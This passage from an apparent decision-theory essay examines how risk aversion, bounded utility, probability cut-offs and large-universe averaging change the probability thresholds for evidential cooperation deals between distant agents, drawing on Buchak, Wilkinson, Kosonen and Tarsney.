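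Other bounded functions become straighter as value accumulates. With x/(x + 100), the deal that costs one unit and promises a million has a threshold of about 1% if nothing of value exists yet. If a million units already exist, the threshold is only about 0.0002%. Utility is then already close to its maximum, but the deal is much easier to justify because the small remaining differences in utility are closer to proportional to the differences in value.

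The deal may also require Alice to give up something that the ceiling doesn't cover. Suppose the effort lowers her utility by one unit in her private life, which she values separately from the good of the universe. With ten thousand units already in existence and B at 1,000, no improvement to the universe can be worth more than about 0.05 units of utility, so she should refuse even if H is certain.

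Existing value also matters when its amount depends on H. Beckstead and Thomas compare two ways of creating good lives. The first would create a trillion times as many lives as the second, with a trillion times the probability, but only if many good lives already exist in another galaxy. They show that a view that puts a ceiling on value will sometimes fail to prefer the first, because its extra lives would come when they add the least value.

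Evidential cooperation may follow the same pattern, because a hypothesis that gives Alice many partners also implies a large universe. If the universe contains 1,000 more units of good when H is true than when it is false, and B is 1,000, her threshold for the million-unit deal rises from 0.1% to about 0.27%. If the difference is 10,000 units, it rises to about 96%. She would then decide mostly by what happens if the universe is small, where her sacrifice achieves nothing and any loss matters more.

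All of this assumes that the large universe is good on balance. If suffering outweighs everything else there, so that it contains 1,000 units less good when H is true, the threshold falls from 0.1% to about 0.04%. Alice's utility function has no floor, so the worse she expects the large universe to be, the more reason she has to cooperate.

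## Risk aversion that gives small probabilities less weight

Alice's ceiling made her refuse large gambles but hardly affected small ones. Dev dislikes the gamble itself, even when little is at stake, and treated a one-in-two chance of doing better as if it were one in four. This kind of caution matters for deals that depend on the strong-correlation hypothesis, H, because it reduces the weight of small probabilities the most.

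### Counting up from the worst outcome

The philosopher Lara Buchak set out a theory of this attitude, risk-weighted expected utility, in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Besides utilities and probabilities, her agents have a function r that turns probabilities into weights. To value a gamble with two outcomes, an agent takes the worse outcome and adds a weighted share of the difference:

value = worse + r(p) × (better − worse)

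Here p is the probability of the better outcome. The function r never decreases as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Dev uses r(p) = p², as does every risk-averse agent below unless stated otherwise. Value is linear throughout.

When there are more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst one and adds each step up to the next, weighted by the chance of getting at least that far. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, calls this a "worst-case-up recipe". Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of a man choosing between a dull job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). He is sure of 1, with an 80% chance of 3 more,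 a 30% chance of another 2 and a 1% chance of a final 1. The expected utility is 4.01, just above the dull job's 4. If he squares the probabilities, the start-up is worth only 3.10. Squaring cuts the weight of the 80% step by 20% and that of the 1% step by 99%.

Buchak holds that this kind of risk aversion can be rational. According to *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026), she thinks sensible means-ends reasoning requires every improvement in a possible outcome to count in a gamble's favour, but not necessarily in proportion to its probability.

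Buchak's theory also allows a pattern of choices made famous by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory can't allow both preferences, whatever the utility function. Buchak's theory with squared probabilities can, if going from $1 million to $5 million adds between 0.21 and 1.99 times as much utility as the first million. *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists three possible responses: give up expected utility theory, as Buchak does; call the preferences irrational; or redescribe the outcomes until the theory fits.

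According to Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Buchak suggests that p² would be a reasonable function for weighting probabilities. But this function greatly reduces the value of long shots. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The gamble cures slightly more people on average, but an agent who squares probabilities values it at about a hundredth of one cure. She would give up the certain cure only for a 1% chance of curing more than 10,000 people.

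### Thresholds for two cautious parties

Suppose Bob would certainly refuse to pay if H were false. If Alice pays, she gets g − l with probability p and −l otherwise, and she values this gamble at −l + r(p) × g. Refusing is worth 0, so paying is better for her if r(p) × g > l, which is the linear condition with r(p) in place of p. Making the same replacement for Bob in Finnveden's two-party condition gives the following thresholds, which are new. A divisible deal requires p⁴ × G > 1 if both parties square their probabilities, and p³ × G > 1 if only one does.

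| Leverage product G | Neither is risk-averse | One is | Both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 33% | 48% | 58% |
| 100 | 10% | 22% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 4.6% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The effect is modest for the original game, where G is 9, and very large in the bottom row. Halving the threshold now requires multiplying the leverage product by sixteen instead of four.

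When only one party is risk-averse, the terms shift in that party's favour. Suppose each side gives H a probability of 5% and can turn $1 into $100 for the other. If both have linear value, Alice will put in $1 as long as Bob puts in more than 20 cents, and Bob will put in up to $5 in return. If Alice squares her probabilities, she weights Bob's help by 0.0025 instead of 0.05 and needs him to put in more than $4. They can then make a deal only if Bob puts in between $4 and $5. Bob also has to know that Alice is risk-averse. If he assumes that she reasons as he does, he will see $1 each as the obvious deal, and she would turn it down.

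In a large world, r(p) also replaces p if the agent is uncertain only about H. In the earlier case where a clipper could gain a billion units or lose a million, squaring probabilities raises her threshold from about 0.1% to about 3.2%.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of p², and an agent's everyday caution doesn't reliably show which function she uses. An agent with r(p) = p^1.5 would value a coin flip for $100 at about $35, and one with r(p) = (p + p²)/2 would value it at $37.50, so they would seem about equally cautious. But when G is 10,000, the threshold is 4.6% if both sides of a deal use the first function and 2% if both use the second. When G is a trillion, the thresholds are 0.01% and 0.0002%, a fiftyfold difference. The difference grows because the second function never cuts the weight of a small probability by more than about half, while p^1.5, like p², cuts it by a larger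 and larger factor as the probability shrinks.

### Why a smaller deal is no easier

Shrinking a divisible deal can make it acceptable to an agent with a smooth bounded utility function, but not to one who squares probabilities. If Alice takes on a fraction t of a deal, its value to her is

t × (r(p) × g − l)

and t has no effect on whether this is positive. She should take the whole deal or none of it.

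For the deal that costs one unit and promises a million, an agent who squares probabilities needs H to have a probability of at least 0.1%, about the same as the agent with a ceiling of 1,000. If the cost and benefit both shrink to a thousandth of their size, the first agent's threshold stays at 0.1%, while the second's falls almost to the linear threshold. If instead the benefit grows to a trillion and the cost stays at one unit, the first agent's threshold falls to 0.0001% and the second's stays at about 0.1%.

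In *First order versus second order risk aversion*, Segal and Spivak (1990) named two ways of responding to small gambles. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone wins or loses a stake. Her risk premium is the most she would pay to avoid the flip. Dev would pay half the stake, whether it is $100 or $1. Alice, with her ceiling of 1,000, would pay about $5 to avoid a $100 flip and only a twentieth of a cent to avoid a $1 flip. Dev's risk aversion is first-order, because his premium shrinks in proportion to the stake. Alice's is second-order, because her premium shrinks with the square of the stake, which makes it negligible for small stakes.

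Segal and Spivak (1996), in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability*, showed that first-order risk aversion is equivalent to a kind of corner in the functions that describe how an agent values gambles. The earlier agent who counted every loss twice as heavily as an equal gain had a simple corner of this kind, and shrinking a deal didn't make her more willing to accept it either. But she was much less cautious than the agent who squares probabilities. When an agent with linear value needs a probability of 1%, she needs about 2% and the agent who squares probabilities needs 10%. When the linear threshold is one in a million, she needs two in a million and the agent who squares probabilities needs one in a thousand.

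With squared probabilities and linear value, Alice's earlier deals on H don't affect whether the next one is worth making. The deals all succeed or fail together, so each adds the same loss to the worse outcome and the same gain to the better one. With a ceiling, by contrast, each deal she had already made raised the probability she needed for the next.

### When the other side might cooperate anyway

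With linear value, it made no difference how likely Bob was to pay if Alice refused. For a risk-averse agent, it matters a great deal. If Bob pays with probability q when Alice refuses and with probability q + c when she pays, her condition is

(r(q + c) − r(q)) × g > l

Suppose her influence, c, is one percentage point. An agent with linear value would value this at 0.01g. An agent who squares probabilities values it at only 0.0001g if Bob's probability rises from 0% to 1%, 0.0101g if it rises from 50% to 51%, and 0.0181g if it rises from 90% to 91%.

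Risk aversion can therefore count in favour of a deal. Suppose Bob's help is worth $80 to Alice, and she has to pay $1 to raise its probability from 90% to 91%. If she had linear value, she would refuse, because one percentage point of $80 is only 80 cents. If she squared probabilities, she would value the change at about $1.45 and pay. She is already likely to get the $80 and worries about losing it. She gives the 10% chance that Bob doesn't help a weight of 19%, and paying cuts that weight to about 17.2%.

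McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1991), in *Paying to Improve Your Chances*, found a similar pattern for agents who maximise expected utility. A homeowner who installs a lightning rod is buying a kind of insurance, because the rod makes an unlikely disaster even less likely, while an aspiring model who pays for a lavish portfolio is gambling on an unlikely success. McGuire and colleagues proved that there is a switching probability, which depends on the people and outcomes involved. If success is more likely than this, the more risk-averse person spends more on improving the chances, and if it is less likely, she spends less. They add that spending more also makes the worst outcome worse, so a cautious person who does so takes on extra risk in one sense. Alice takes on the same kind of risk, because she could lose her dollar and get nothing from Bob.

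Etner and Jeleva (2012) showed in *Underestimation of probability modifications* that, for risk-weighted agents with linear value, the slope of r determines how much a small change in probability is worth. They call someone a "fatalist" if that person responds less to such changes than an expected utility maximiser would. If r(p) = p², the slope is 2p, so the agent is fatalistic about changes in chances below one half and overreacts to changes in chances above it.

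In a deal that depends on H, Bob's starting probability comes from what he would do if H were false. The table assumes that G is 10,000, that both parties square their probabilities, and that each thinks the other equally likely to cooperate if H is false.

| Chance that the other side cooperates if H is false | Probability that H must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 1% |
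| 90% | 0.56% |

When the starting probability is 50%, the threshold is the same as with linear value. Above 50%, caution lowers the threshold, but never below about half the linear one, because the slope of p² is never more than 2. When the starting probability is low, there is no such limit on how far caution can raise the threshold.

Distant agents probably belong near the top of the table. If most of them have never heard of this kind of cooperation, as Oesterheld supposes, they are unlikely to make sacrifices for strangers in another galaxy. Alice could start from a higher probability only if she had reason to think her particular partners were already convinced.

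People's actual choices often don't fit p². Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function* describes a typical curve that overweights probabilities up to about one third and underweights larger ones. People with such a curve take risks for small chances of a gain. They would need a lower probability of H than an agent with linear value does, if their partners would otherwise refuse. Etner and Jeleva point out that curves of this shape can be flat in the middle, so that a person responds strongly to changes near 0% or 100% and weakly to changes in between. Buchak's theory concerns which preferences are rational, so this evidence doesn't count against it, but it does make p² a doubtful guess about what distant agents are like.

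### Ignoring small probabilities altogether

Squaring a small probability reduces its weight but never to zero, so a large enough benefit still makes the deal worthwhile, however unlikely H is. Some philosophers think that a rational agent may, or must, treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) traces the idea to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who used it in response to a game with an infinite expected payout. Among recent defenders, Nicholas Smith considers it permissible, because decision-making is a practical activity that can't demand infinite precision. Bradley Monton considers it required. He argues that merely reducing the weight of small probabilities is not enough, since a larger payoff can always make up for the reduction, and this objection applies to p².

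Proposed cut-offs differ enormously. Kosonen mentions three in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests one in two quadrillion, though he thinks the right figure varies somewhat from person to person. A 1% chance of H is above all three cut-offs. A one-in-a-million chance, which could be enough for a deal under linear value if G were a trillion, is above only Monton's.

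Suppose Alice's cut-off is 0.1%. If she gives H a probability of 1%, she should take it into account. But H could be true in many ways. For example, the two minds might match because they evolved under similar pressures, or because they met the same argument in the same form. If Alice lists twenty such variants with a probability of 0.05% each, they all fall below the cut-off and she should ignore H completely, even though only her description of the possibilities has changed, not her evidence or the deal. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this approach "inescapably partition-sensitive", meaning that an agent's choices depend on how she divides up the possibilities.

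Kosonen considers fixing this by treating outcomes with the same utility as a single outcome. If Bob's help is worth exactly $1,000 in all twenty variants, they again form one outcome with a probability of 1%. But if it is worth $1,000 in one, $1,001 in the next and so on, they count as separate outcomes again, each too unlikely to be given any weight. She does not think this fully solves the problem, because tiny differences in utility are easy to find.

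Buchak's formula avoids this difficulty by squaring the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The chance of getting at least $1,000 from Bob is 1% however many variants of H Alice lists, so small differences between the variants barely affect the result. If she squared the probability of each variant and added up the results, splitting H into twenty would reduce its weight from 0.0001 to 0.000005.

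What Kosonen calls tail discounting builds in a cut-off in a similar way. An agent ranks the possible outcomes and ignores the very worst and the very best. Suppose Alice ignores 0.1% at each end and rescales the rest. An H with a probability of 1% then has a weight of about 0.9%, whether or not it is split into smaller possibilities. If H has a probability of 0.05%, she ignores it entirely. This is equivalent to a risk-weighted theory in which r is flat at both ends. Buchak's version rules out such an r because an improvement in a very unlikely outcome would then count for nothing. Kosonen's main objection is that someone who follows the rule can end up paying for something she could have kept for free.

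Cut-offs also make an agent insensitive to whatever falls below them. Alice would not care whether H had a probability of 0.09% or one in a trillion, or whether Bob's help was worth a thousand dollars or a trillion. Even if cooperating cost her nothing, she would have no reason to do it for a 0.05% chance of his help. She could use ignored probabilities to break ties, but Kosonen notes that more complicated versions of the problem remain. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* also raises the objection that nothing justifies a sudden change in the rules of rational choice at any particular probability. An epistemic defence of rounding down might suit H better than most hypotheses, because no outcome ever corrects an agent's estimate of H's probability. But that is a reason to distrust the estimate, which could be too low as well as too high.

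Another objection concerns cooperation. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with only a tiny chance of stopping it. If all of them try, they will probably succeed. If every operator ignores the tiny chance of making a difference, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. To avoid this result, she argues, the rule would have to take other people's choices into account. An evidential agent already does this if she is confident that the other operators will choose as she does, because success is then likely if she tries. But if she thinks there is only a 0.05% chance that their choices match hers, a rule that ignores chances below 0.1% would make her ignore that possibility too.

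### Which agents accept a long shot

Alice's attitude to risk might also affect p. Suppose G is 10,000 and she gives H a probability of 2%. With linear value, she should accept the deal, while an agent who squares probabilities should refuse. If she accepts because she reasons linearly, her choice is good evidence that other linear reasoners accept, but perhaps not that more cautious agents do. Differences in attitudes to risk could therefore reduce her influence.

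Some support for this comes from *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson 2022), which argues that evidential decision theory makes people risk-neutral in practice when they make moral decisions. Wilkinson observes that similar agents act alike partly because they respond to their desires in similar ways, so someone who already knows her own desires can still learn about others from what she chooses. If her attitude to risk is part of how she responds, her choice should be better evidence about agents who share that attitude.

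Suppose two agents each think there is a 50% chance that the other reasons linearly, and their choices can match only if both do. Each must then give H a probability of more than 2% conditional on both reasoning linearly, because their doubt about this halves the overall probability. If the chance is only 10%, the required conditional probability rises to 10%, the same as if both had been risk-averse. This matters if Alice estimated p from how similar the two minds are in general, without considering their attitudes to risk.

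In a large world, the same doubt need not make a deal harder, because linear clippers lose influence over cautious clippers as well as cautious staplers. Suppose 80% of clippers and 20% of staplers reason linearly, the two groups are the same size, and all linear reasoners match if H is true and are otherwise unrelated. A linear clipper then has a quarter as much influence over staplers as over clippers, and a linear stapler has four times as much over clippers as over staplers. The product of the two ratios is 1, as it would be if everyone reasoned linearly. In effect, the linear reasoners trade among themselves. Because fewer staplers take part, each one that does has to give four times as much as before, which could be more than it has. If they have enough, the deal fails only if one of the groups has no linear reasoners.

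The argument also assumes that Alice's linear calculation is what her choice has in common with Bob's. They might instead share a more general procedure, such as looking for terms that each would accept by their own standards and then keeping to them. In the earlier example with a 5% probability of H, a linear Bob and a cautious Alice could both accept a deal at $4.50, and each one's acceptance could be evidence about the other's even though they weight the 5% differently. At 2%, no terms would suit both, so a linear agent loses nothing by having little influence over a cautious one.

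Agents with different attitudes to risk may share some reasoning, but how much is as hard to check as any other claim about influence. If distant evolved agents are like the people in Prelec's account, many who accept a long shot will do so because they overweight small chances, so Alice's careful averaging may be poor evidence about them.

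## Whether a large world averages the risk away

Averaging over a large universe removes much of the risk in ordinary gambles for an evidential agent, but it can't remove the risk in a bet on the strong-correlation hypothesis, H, if H is true for all the agents together or for none of them. In ordinary gambles, she is like an insurance company that dislikes risk as much as its customers do but can take on their risks because it sells thousands of policies and the claims roughly average out. Each of her choices is evidence about a huge number of similar choices elsewhere, and the results of those choices may average out too. If this also worked for bets on H, she would have little risk left to be averse to, and the higher thresholds in the previous section would make no practical difference.

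### From one gamble to very many

In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson describes an agent who can either be sure of saving one drowning person or spin a roulette wheel. If the wheel lands on zero, one of its 37 numbers, she saves 38 people, and otherwise she saves nobody. Spinning saves slightly more than one person on average. But if she squares her probabilities, she values a spin at only about 0.03 of a life, so she chooses the certain rescue.

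Wilkinson argues that if she accepts evidential decision theory, she should spin. His empirical premise is that the universe contains a vast number of decision-makers like her, who face choices with similar stakes and odds, and that her choice is at least weak evidence about theirs. If she spins, she should expect many more of them to spin too. His moral premise is that lives saved far away count as much as lives saved nearby, and that their value adds up. She is therefore comparing many spins with equally many certain rescues. If the wheels are independent, the law of large numbers implies that the average result per spin approaches 38/37 as the number of spins grows.

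Buchak's formula gives the number of spins at which this changes her choice. An agent who squares her probabilities values the total from many independent gambles at roughly its average minus 0.56 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from the average. The average grows in proportion to the number of spins, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so her discount per spin shrinks. She would value 1,000 spins at about 917 lives, so she would still prefer 1,000 certain rescues, although Wilkinson says that 1,000 spins would be enough to change her mind. She values the two options about equally at 16,500 spins, and she values a million spins at about 1,023,500 lives.

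Wilkinson accepts that, for any finite number of correlated agents, a sufficiently risk-averse one would still favour the certain rescues. His full conclusion, that risk aversion makes no difference, requires infinitely many correlated agents. Both totals are then infinite, so he compares them with a principle called Expansionism, which compares the value of the two outcomes within some distance of a point in space and time, and lets that distance grow. One outcome is better if, for every starting point, its total stays higher beyond some distance. With infinitely many independent wheels, the outcome in which everyone spins is better in this sense with probability 1, so an agent has no reason to refuse to spin, however cautious she is.

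Several leading cosmological theories imply that infinitely many such agents exist, and Wilkinson suspects that the probability of this is quite high, perhaps above a half. He thinks even 0.1% would be enough, because an infinite gain at those odds should outweigh any finite loss. An agent who squares her probabilities would agree. An agent who ignores chances that small would disagree, and one with a ceiling on her utility might too. Wilkinson considers such attitudes extreme, which is easier to accept when the chance of an infinite gain is 50% than when it is 0.1%.

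He also has to assume that agents who tend to do the opposite of what she does are in the minority. If they were the majority, her decision to spin would be evidence that fewer people were spinning. He defends the assumption by induction from the people she knows. They often choose differently from her, but her choosing an option is not usually evidence that they won't choose it. If most agents did tend to do the opposite of what she does, it would be a strange coincidence that she had met only the exceptions.

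The argument covers only moral decisions, because someone investing for her own retirement can ignore how strangers' investments in another galaxy turn out. It still applies to evidential cooperators, who already care about distant places.

### The same argument within one life

Philosophers have also used averaging to argue against risk aversion without assuming evidential decision theory. A person makes many risky decisions over her lifetime, and she will almost certainly do better if she always chooses the option with the highest expected value. Even a cautious person should therefore want to follow that policy. But she also needs a reason to follow it each time, when the gamble in front of her still looks too risky. One proposal is resolute choice, which says she should pick the best plan for the whole series and stick to it.

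Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, extends the argument from one person's decisions to everyone's. Suppose officials around the world each face a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response saves 400 for certain, and the other has a 50% chance of saving everyone. After 100 independent outbreaks, the chance that the risky policy has saved no more people than the safe one is about 2.8%. A cautious official could reply that she controls one outbreak and can't influence the other officials. Zhao answers that the official would be exempting herself, without reason, from a rule she wants everyone else to follow. An evidential agent can answer more directly, because her own choice is evidence about whether the others will take the risk.

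In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson defends risk aversion against arguments of this kind, partly on the grounds that people don't live long enough for the risk to average out. In the earlier choice between one certain cure for blindness and a 1% chance of 101 cures, an agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the certain cures until the choice comes up more than 2,540 times. Under Buchak's formula, an agent who squares probabilities prefers them until about 320,000 repetitions. Wilkinson mistakenly gives this second figure as 11, but the formula values 11 of the gambles at about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 certain ones.

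He also points out that some of the most important decisions come up only once. Truman did not repeatedly decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and no series of small gambles could average out the risk in that decision. A person who doesn't commit to a plan for her whole life will also become cautious again near the end of her life, when few decisions remain.

A large universe weakens all of these defences if the agent accepts evidential decision theory. Even if she makes a decision only once, a vast number of distant agents may each make it once too, which could easily supply 320,000 repetitions. She also doesn't need to commit to a plan, because those agents, not her future self, make the other choices, and her own choice is evidence about theirs.

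Two of Wilkinson's exceptions still apply when the number of agents is finite. If two options have exactly the same expected value, a cautious agent prefers the safer one however often the choice is repeated. If her utility function is exponential, repetition never changes her ranking of independent gambles. Alice's bounded utility function is exponential, so she would refuse a million independent copies of any gamble she would refuse once.

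### Facts that every gamble shares

Averaging works only if the gambles are independent enough. Zhao illustrates this with a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100. Dev, who squares his probabilities, values one flip at −$25 and refuses it. He would value 100 independent flips at about $4,150. But if a single toss settled all 100 bets, he would win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and he would value that at −$2,500, exactly 100 times as bad as one flip. Similarly, Zhao doesn't apply the long-run argument to doubt about which moral theory is correct, because the correct theory is the same on every occasion.

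Wilkinson considers the possibility that distant outcomes depend on each other, using a theorem by the mathematician Sergei Bernstein that allows some dependence. The average still converges if the variance of each gamble is bounded and the correlation between gambles fades towards zero as they get further apart. Wilkinson finds it plausible that the correlation fades, because the result of an action here should be less and less evidence about the results of similar actions further away.

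Critics have replied that many correlations would not weaken with distance. What makes a creature conscious and the answer to an open question in mathematics are presumably the same in every galaxy. If an action's success depends on such a fact, it succeeds or fails everywhere for the same reason. An infinite universe should also contain infinitely many near-identical agents in near-identical situations, whose actions would tend to turn out alike however far apart they are. Wilkinson could exclude those agents from the average, but he would then ignore infinitely many outcomes that matter to the agent making the decision.

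One reply, made in discussions of ECL, is to average the outcomes separately under each possibility for the shared facts, and then combine those averages. Wilkinson mentions a choice between a 50% chance of saving three people and saving one for certain. Suppose the first option is a treatment whose success rate is either 90% everywhere or 10% everywhere, with equal probability. Over many patients, it saves an average of 2.7 people per attempt in the first case and 0.3 in the second. An agent who squares her probabilities values this at 0.3 + 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.9 per attempt, so she still prefers to save one person for certain.

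If the two possible success rates were 80% and 20%, she would value the treatment at 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 1.05 per attempt and choose it. The expected number of people saved is 1.5 in both versions. Averaging removes the luck of individual patients but not the doubt about whether the treatment works, so her risk aversion changes her choice when that doubt is large enough.

### A bet on the correlation itself

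Whether averaging helps with a deal depends on why the agent gives H a small probability. Suppose Alice has a billion possible partners, none of whom would otherwise cooperate. If each has an independent 1% chance of matching her, she can expect about ten million to cooperate when she does, and squaring her probabilities lowers that figure by less than 2,000. But if her doubt is about the method for judging correlations, H is a single fact about all of them, so either all billion will match her or none will. Squaring her 1% chance then makes the deal worth only 100,000 cooperators to her, and a larger universe gives her more partners without reducing the risk.

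This doubt matters much more for a deal than for Wilkinson's roulette wheel. If Alice spins the wheel, she wants as many agents as possible to copy her, because every extra spin saves slightly more than one person on average. If she has less influence than she hoped, she gains less. But if she makes a sacrifice for staplers and they don't copy her, each additional clipper that does copy her increases her loss.

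To work out how large a deal's benefits must be, suppose that there are as many clippers as staplers. If H is true, everyone in both groups follows a clipper who cooperates. If H is false, a share *a* of the clippers follows her and no staplers do. Nobody cooperates without her. In a large enough population, the share *a* is almost certain, because the uncertainty about individual clippers averages out.

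As before, each clipper's part costs l₁, and each stapler's part brings the clippers k × g₁, where k is the size of the staplers' contribution. If H is true, the net gain per clipper is k × g₁ − l₁. If it is false, the loss is a × l₁. By Buchak's formula, cooperating is worthwhile for clippers if

−a × l₁ + r(p) × (k × g₁ − l₁ + a × l₁) > 0

which rearranges to

(k × g₁) / l₁ > 1 − a + a/r(p)

Staplers have the corresponding condition, with g₂ / (k × l₂) on the left. Multiplying the two conditions cancels k and gives the leverage product that a deal needs:

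G > (1 − a + a/r(p))²

This condition is new, though derived from Buchak's theory and Finnveden's model. If r(p) = p, it reduces to the earlier condition for linear value. The table compares the two conditions when H has a probability of 1%.

| Own-kind influence if H is false (a) | G must exceed, linear value | G must exceed, squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 0.2 | 433 | 4 million |
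| 0.01 | 3.96 | 10,200 |
| 0.001 | 1.21 | 121 |
| 0.0001 | 1.02 | 4 |
| 0.00001 | 1.002 | 1.2 |

The deal becomes easy for an agent with linear value once *a* is well below p, which is 1% here. For an agent who squares her probabilities, *a* must be well below p², or 0.01%. An influence of 0.1% over one's own kind is therefore negligible for the first agent but a serious obstacle for the second.

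In the earlier case of a billion clippers and a billion staplers, with G at 4 and *a* at 0.001, a clipper could gain a billion units or lose a million. If she squares her probabilities, she values cooperating at about −900,000 units. Lowering *a* to 0.00001 changes only her possible loss, which falls to 10,000 units, and she then values cooperating at about +90,000.

Squaring probabilities also raises the threshold for p. In the paperclip example, where G is 6, the threshold rises from about 12% to about 35% if *a* is 0.2, and from about 0.07% to about 2.6% if *a* is 0.001. If only one of the two groups is cautious, the leverage needed lies between the two columns of the table. For a probability of 1%, it is about 41,600 if *a* is 0.2 and about 12 if *a* is 0.001.

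Risk aversion hardly matters if Alice influences nobody when H is false. In that case nobody copies her sacrifice if H is false, so the only loss is her own. Defenders of ECL find this view odd, but a deal is safest if it is true.

Her own sacrifice still counts, so *a* can't be smaller than one divided by the number of clippers, which is one in a billion if there are a billion clippers. If p is 1%, this minimum makes almost no difference, and any G above about 1.00002 is enough. But if p is 0.003%, its square is also about one in a billion, and G must exceed 4. If p is one in a million, an agent who squares her probabilities needs a G of about a million, while an agent with linear value needs only about 1.002. The probability at which caution starts to matter again falls with the square root of the population, so a hundred times as many clippers would lower it tenfold.

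An infinite population would remove that last limit, but it wouldn't by itself justify deals in which *a* is substantial. In discussing uncertainty about the size of the universe, Wilkinson compares an infinite gain with a finite loss. But if a fixed share of infinitely many clippers follows Alice when H is false, her possible loss is infinite too. Neither choice is then sure to turn out better, and she has to weigh the gain per clipper against the loss per clipper, as in the formula.

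### Uncertainty about everything else

A large universe might reduce the effects of caution in another way, even if nobody copies Alice. She doesn't know how much value the universe already contains, and the risk in her own decision may be tiny compared with that uncertainty. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) shows when this would require a cautious agent to choose by expected value.

Tarsney's argument uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits choosing a dominated option. Buchak's theory of risk-averse choice also rules this out, so a dominance argument applies to risk-averse agents as well as to those with linear value.

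On its own, a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it might make things worse. This can change when the agent also faces a large and uncertain amount of background value. For any total the agent might hope to reach, success helps if the background falls short of that total by two lives or less, and failure hurts if the background exceeds it by less than one life. Success and failure are equally likely, but the range in which success helps is twice as wide. So if the background probabilities change slowly enough from one level to the next, the gamble raises the chance of reaching every total.

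For this to work, the background must be spread out, and probability must not fall too quickly as totals become more extreme in either direction. In Tarsney's example, the agent is 95% sure that the background is within 500 lives of its central value. She can take a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. Expected value favours the gamble if the chance of saving them is above 25%. With this background, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%, so a cautious agent can disagree with expected value only when the chance is between 25% and about 25.2%.

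Long shots leave her much more room. Tarsney proves that if someone keeps replacing a gamble's gains with larger and less likely ones, while keeping the expected value the same, the gamble eventually stops dominating. Using the same kind of background for a deal that costs l and brings g if H is true, the deal dominates refusing if

p > (1 − e^(−l/s)) / (1 − e^(−g/s))

where s measures how spread out the background is, and is about 167 lives in Tarsney's example. He does not apply his result to deals, so this threshold is new. It is identical to the threshold for Alice's bounded utility function, except that s replaces the ceiling, B. For a cost of one life and a benefit of ten, the threshold is 10.3%, close to the 10% for linear value. If the benefit is a million lives, it is about 0.6%, thousands of times higher than the linear threshold of 0.0001%.

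Below the threshold, stochastic dominance allows a cautious agent to refuse and a bolder one to accept. Tarsney welcomes this result because he regards long shots with a high expected value as optional. He adds that a 95% range of plus or minus 500 lives is implausibly narrow for someone who cares about all the value in the universe. For very large benefits, the threshold is roughly l/s, so a background a thousand times as spread out would divide the threshold by about a thousand.

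In a large world, however, the cost has to include the losses of everyone who follows her. The clipper who could gain a billion units or lose a million refused at a probability of 1% when she squared her probabilities and ignored the background. She would have to accept if her 95% range for the background were plus or minus about 300 million units, which may be modest for a universe with billions of agents. But if *a* rose from 0.001 to 0.2, no amount of background uncertainty could make her accept, because the deal would have a negative expected value.

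The background also has no effect on someone who is cautious about the difference she makes, since she doesn't count value that exists either way. For someone who is cautious about the total, Tarsney's result requires the background to be independent of both her choice and its outcome. Shared facts may break this independence too. For example, if we don't know which creatures are conscious, the answer may determine both how much value the universe already holds and how much good her action does. H may also be connected to the background, because a universe with many potential partners probably contains more of everything. If that means more good, the background adds to the deal's risk, because the deal pays off mainly where things are already going well and Alice's sacrifice is wasted mainly where they aren't.

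## Finding out about the correlation before paying

So far, Alice has had to choose while unsure whether the strong-correlation hypothesis, H, is true, and H is unlikely. If she could check first and pay only if H turned out to be true, she would risk only the resources needed to check, which may be much less than the deal requires.

### The price of looking

In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and each can first press a button that reveals the same piece of evidence. If the evidence is favourable, each has an influence of 0.5 over the other, and paying gains $0.50 in expectation, as in the original game. If it is unfavourable, the influence is 0.1, and paying loses $0.70 in expectation.

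Suppose favourable evidence has a probability of 1%. If Alice pays without looking, she expects to lose about 69 cents (99% of $0.70, minus 1% of $0.50). If she looks and pays only when the evidence is favourable, she expects to gain half a cent minus the cost of looking, so she comes out ahead as long as looking costs less than half a cent. Without the button, paying would be worthwhile only if favourable evidence were more than 58% likely.

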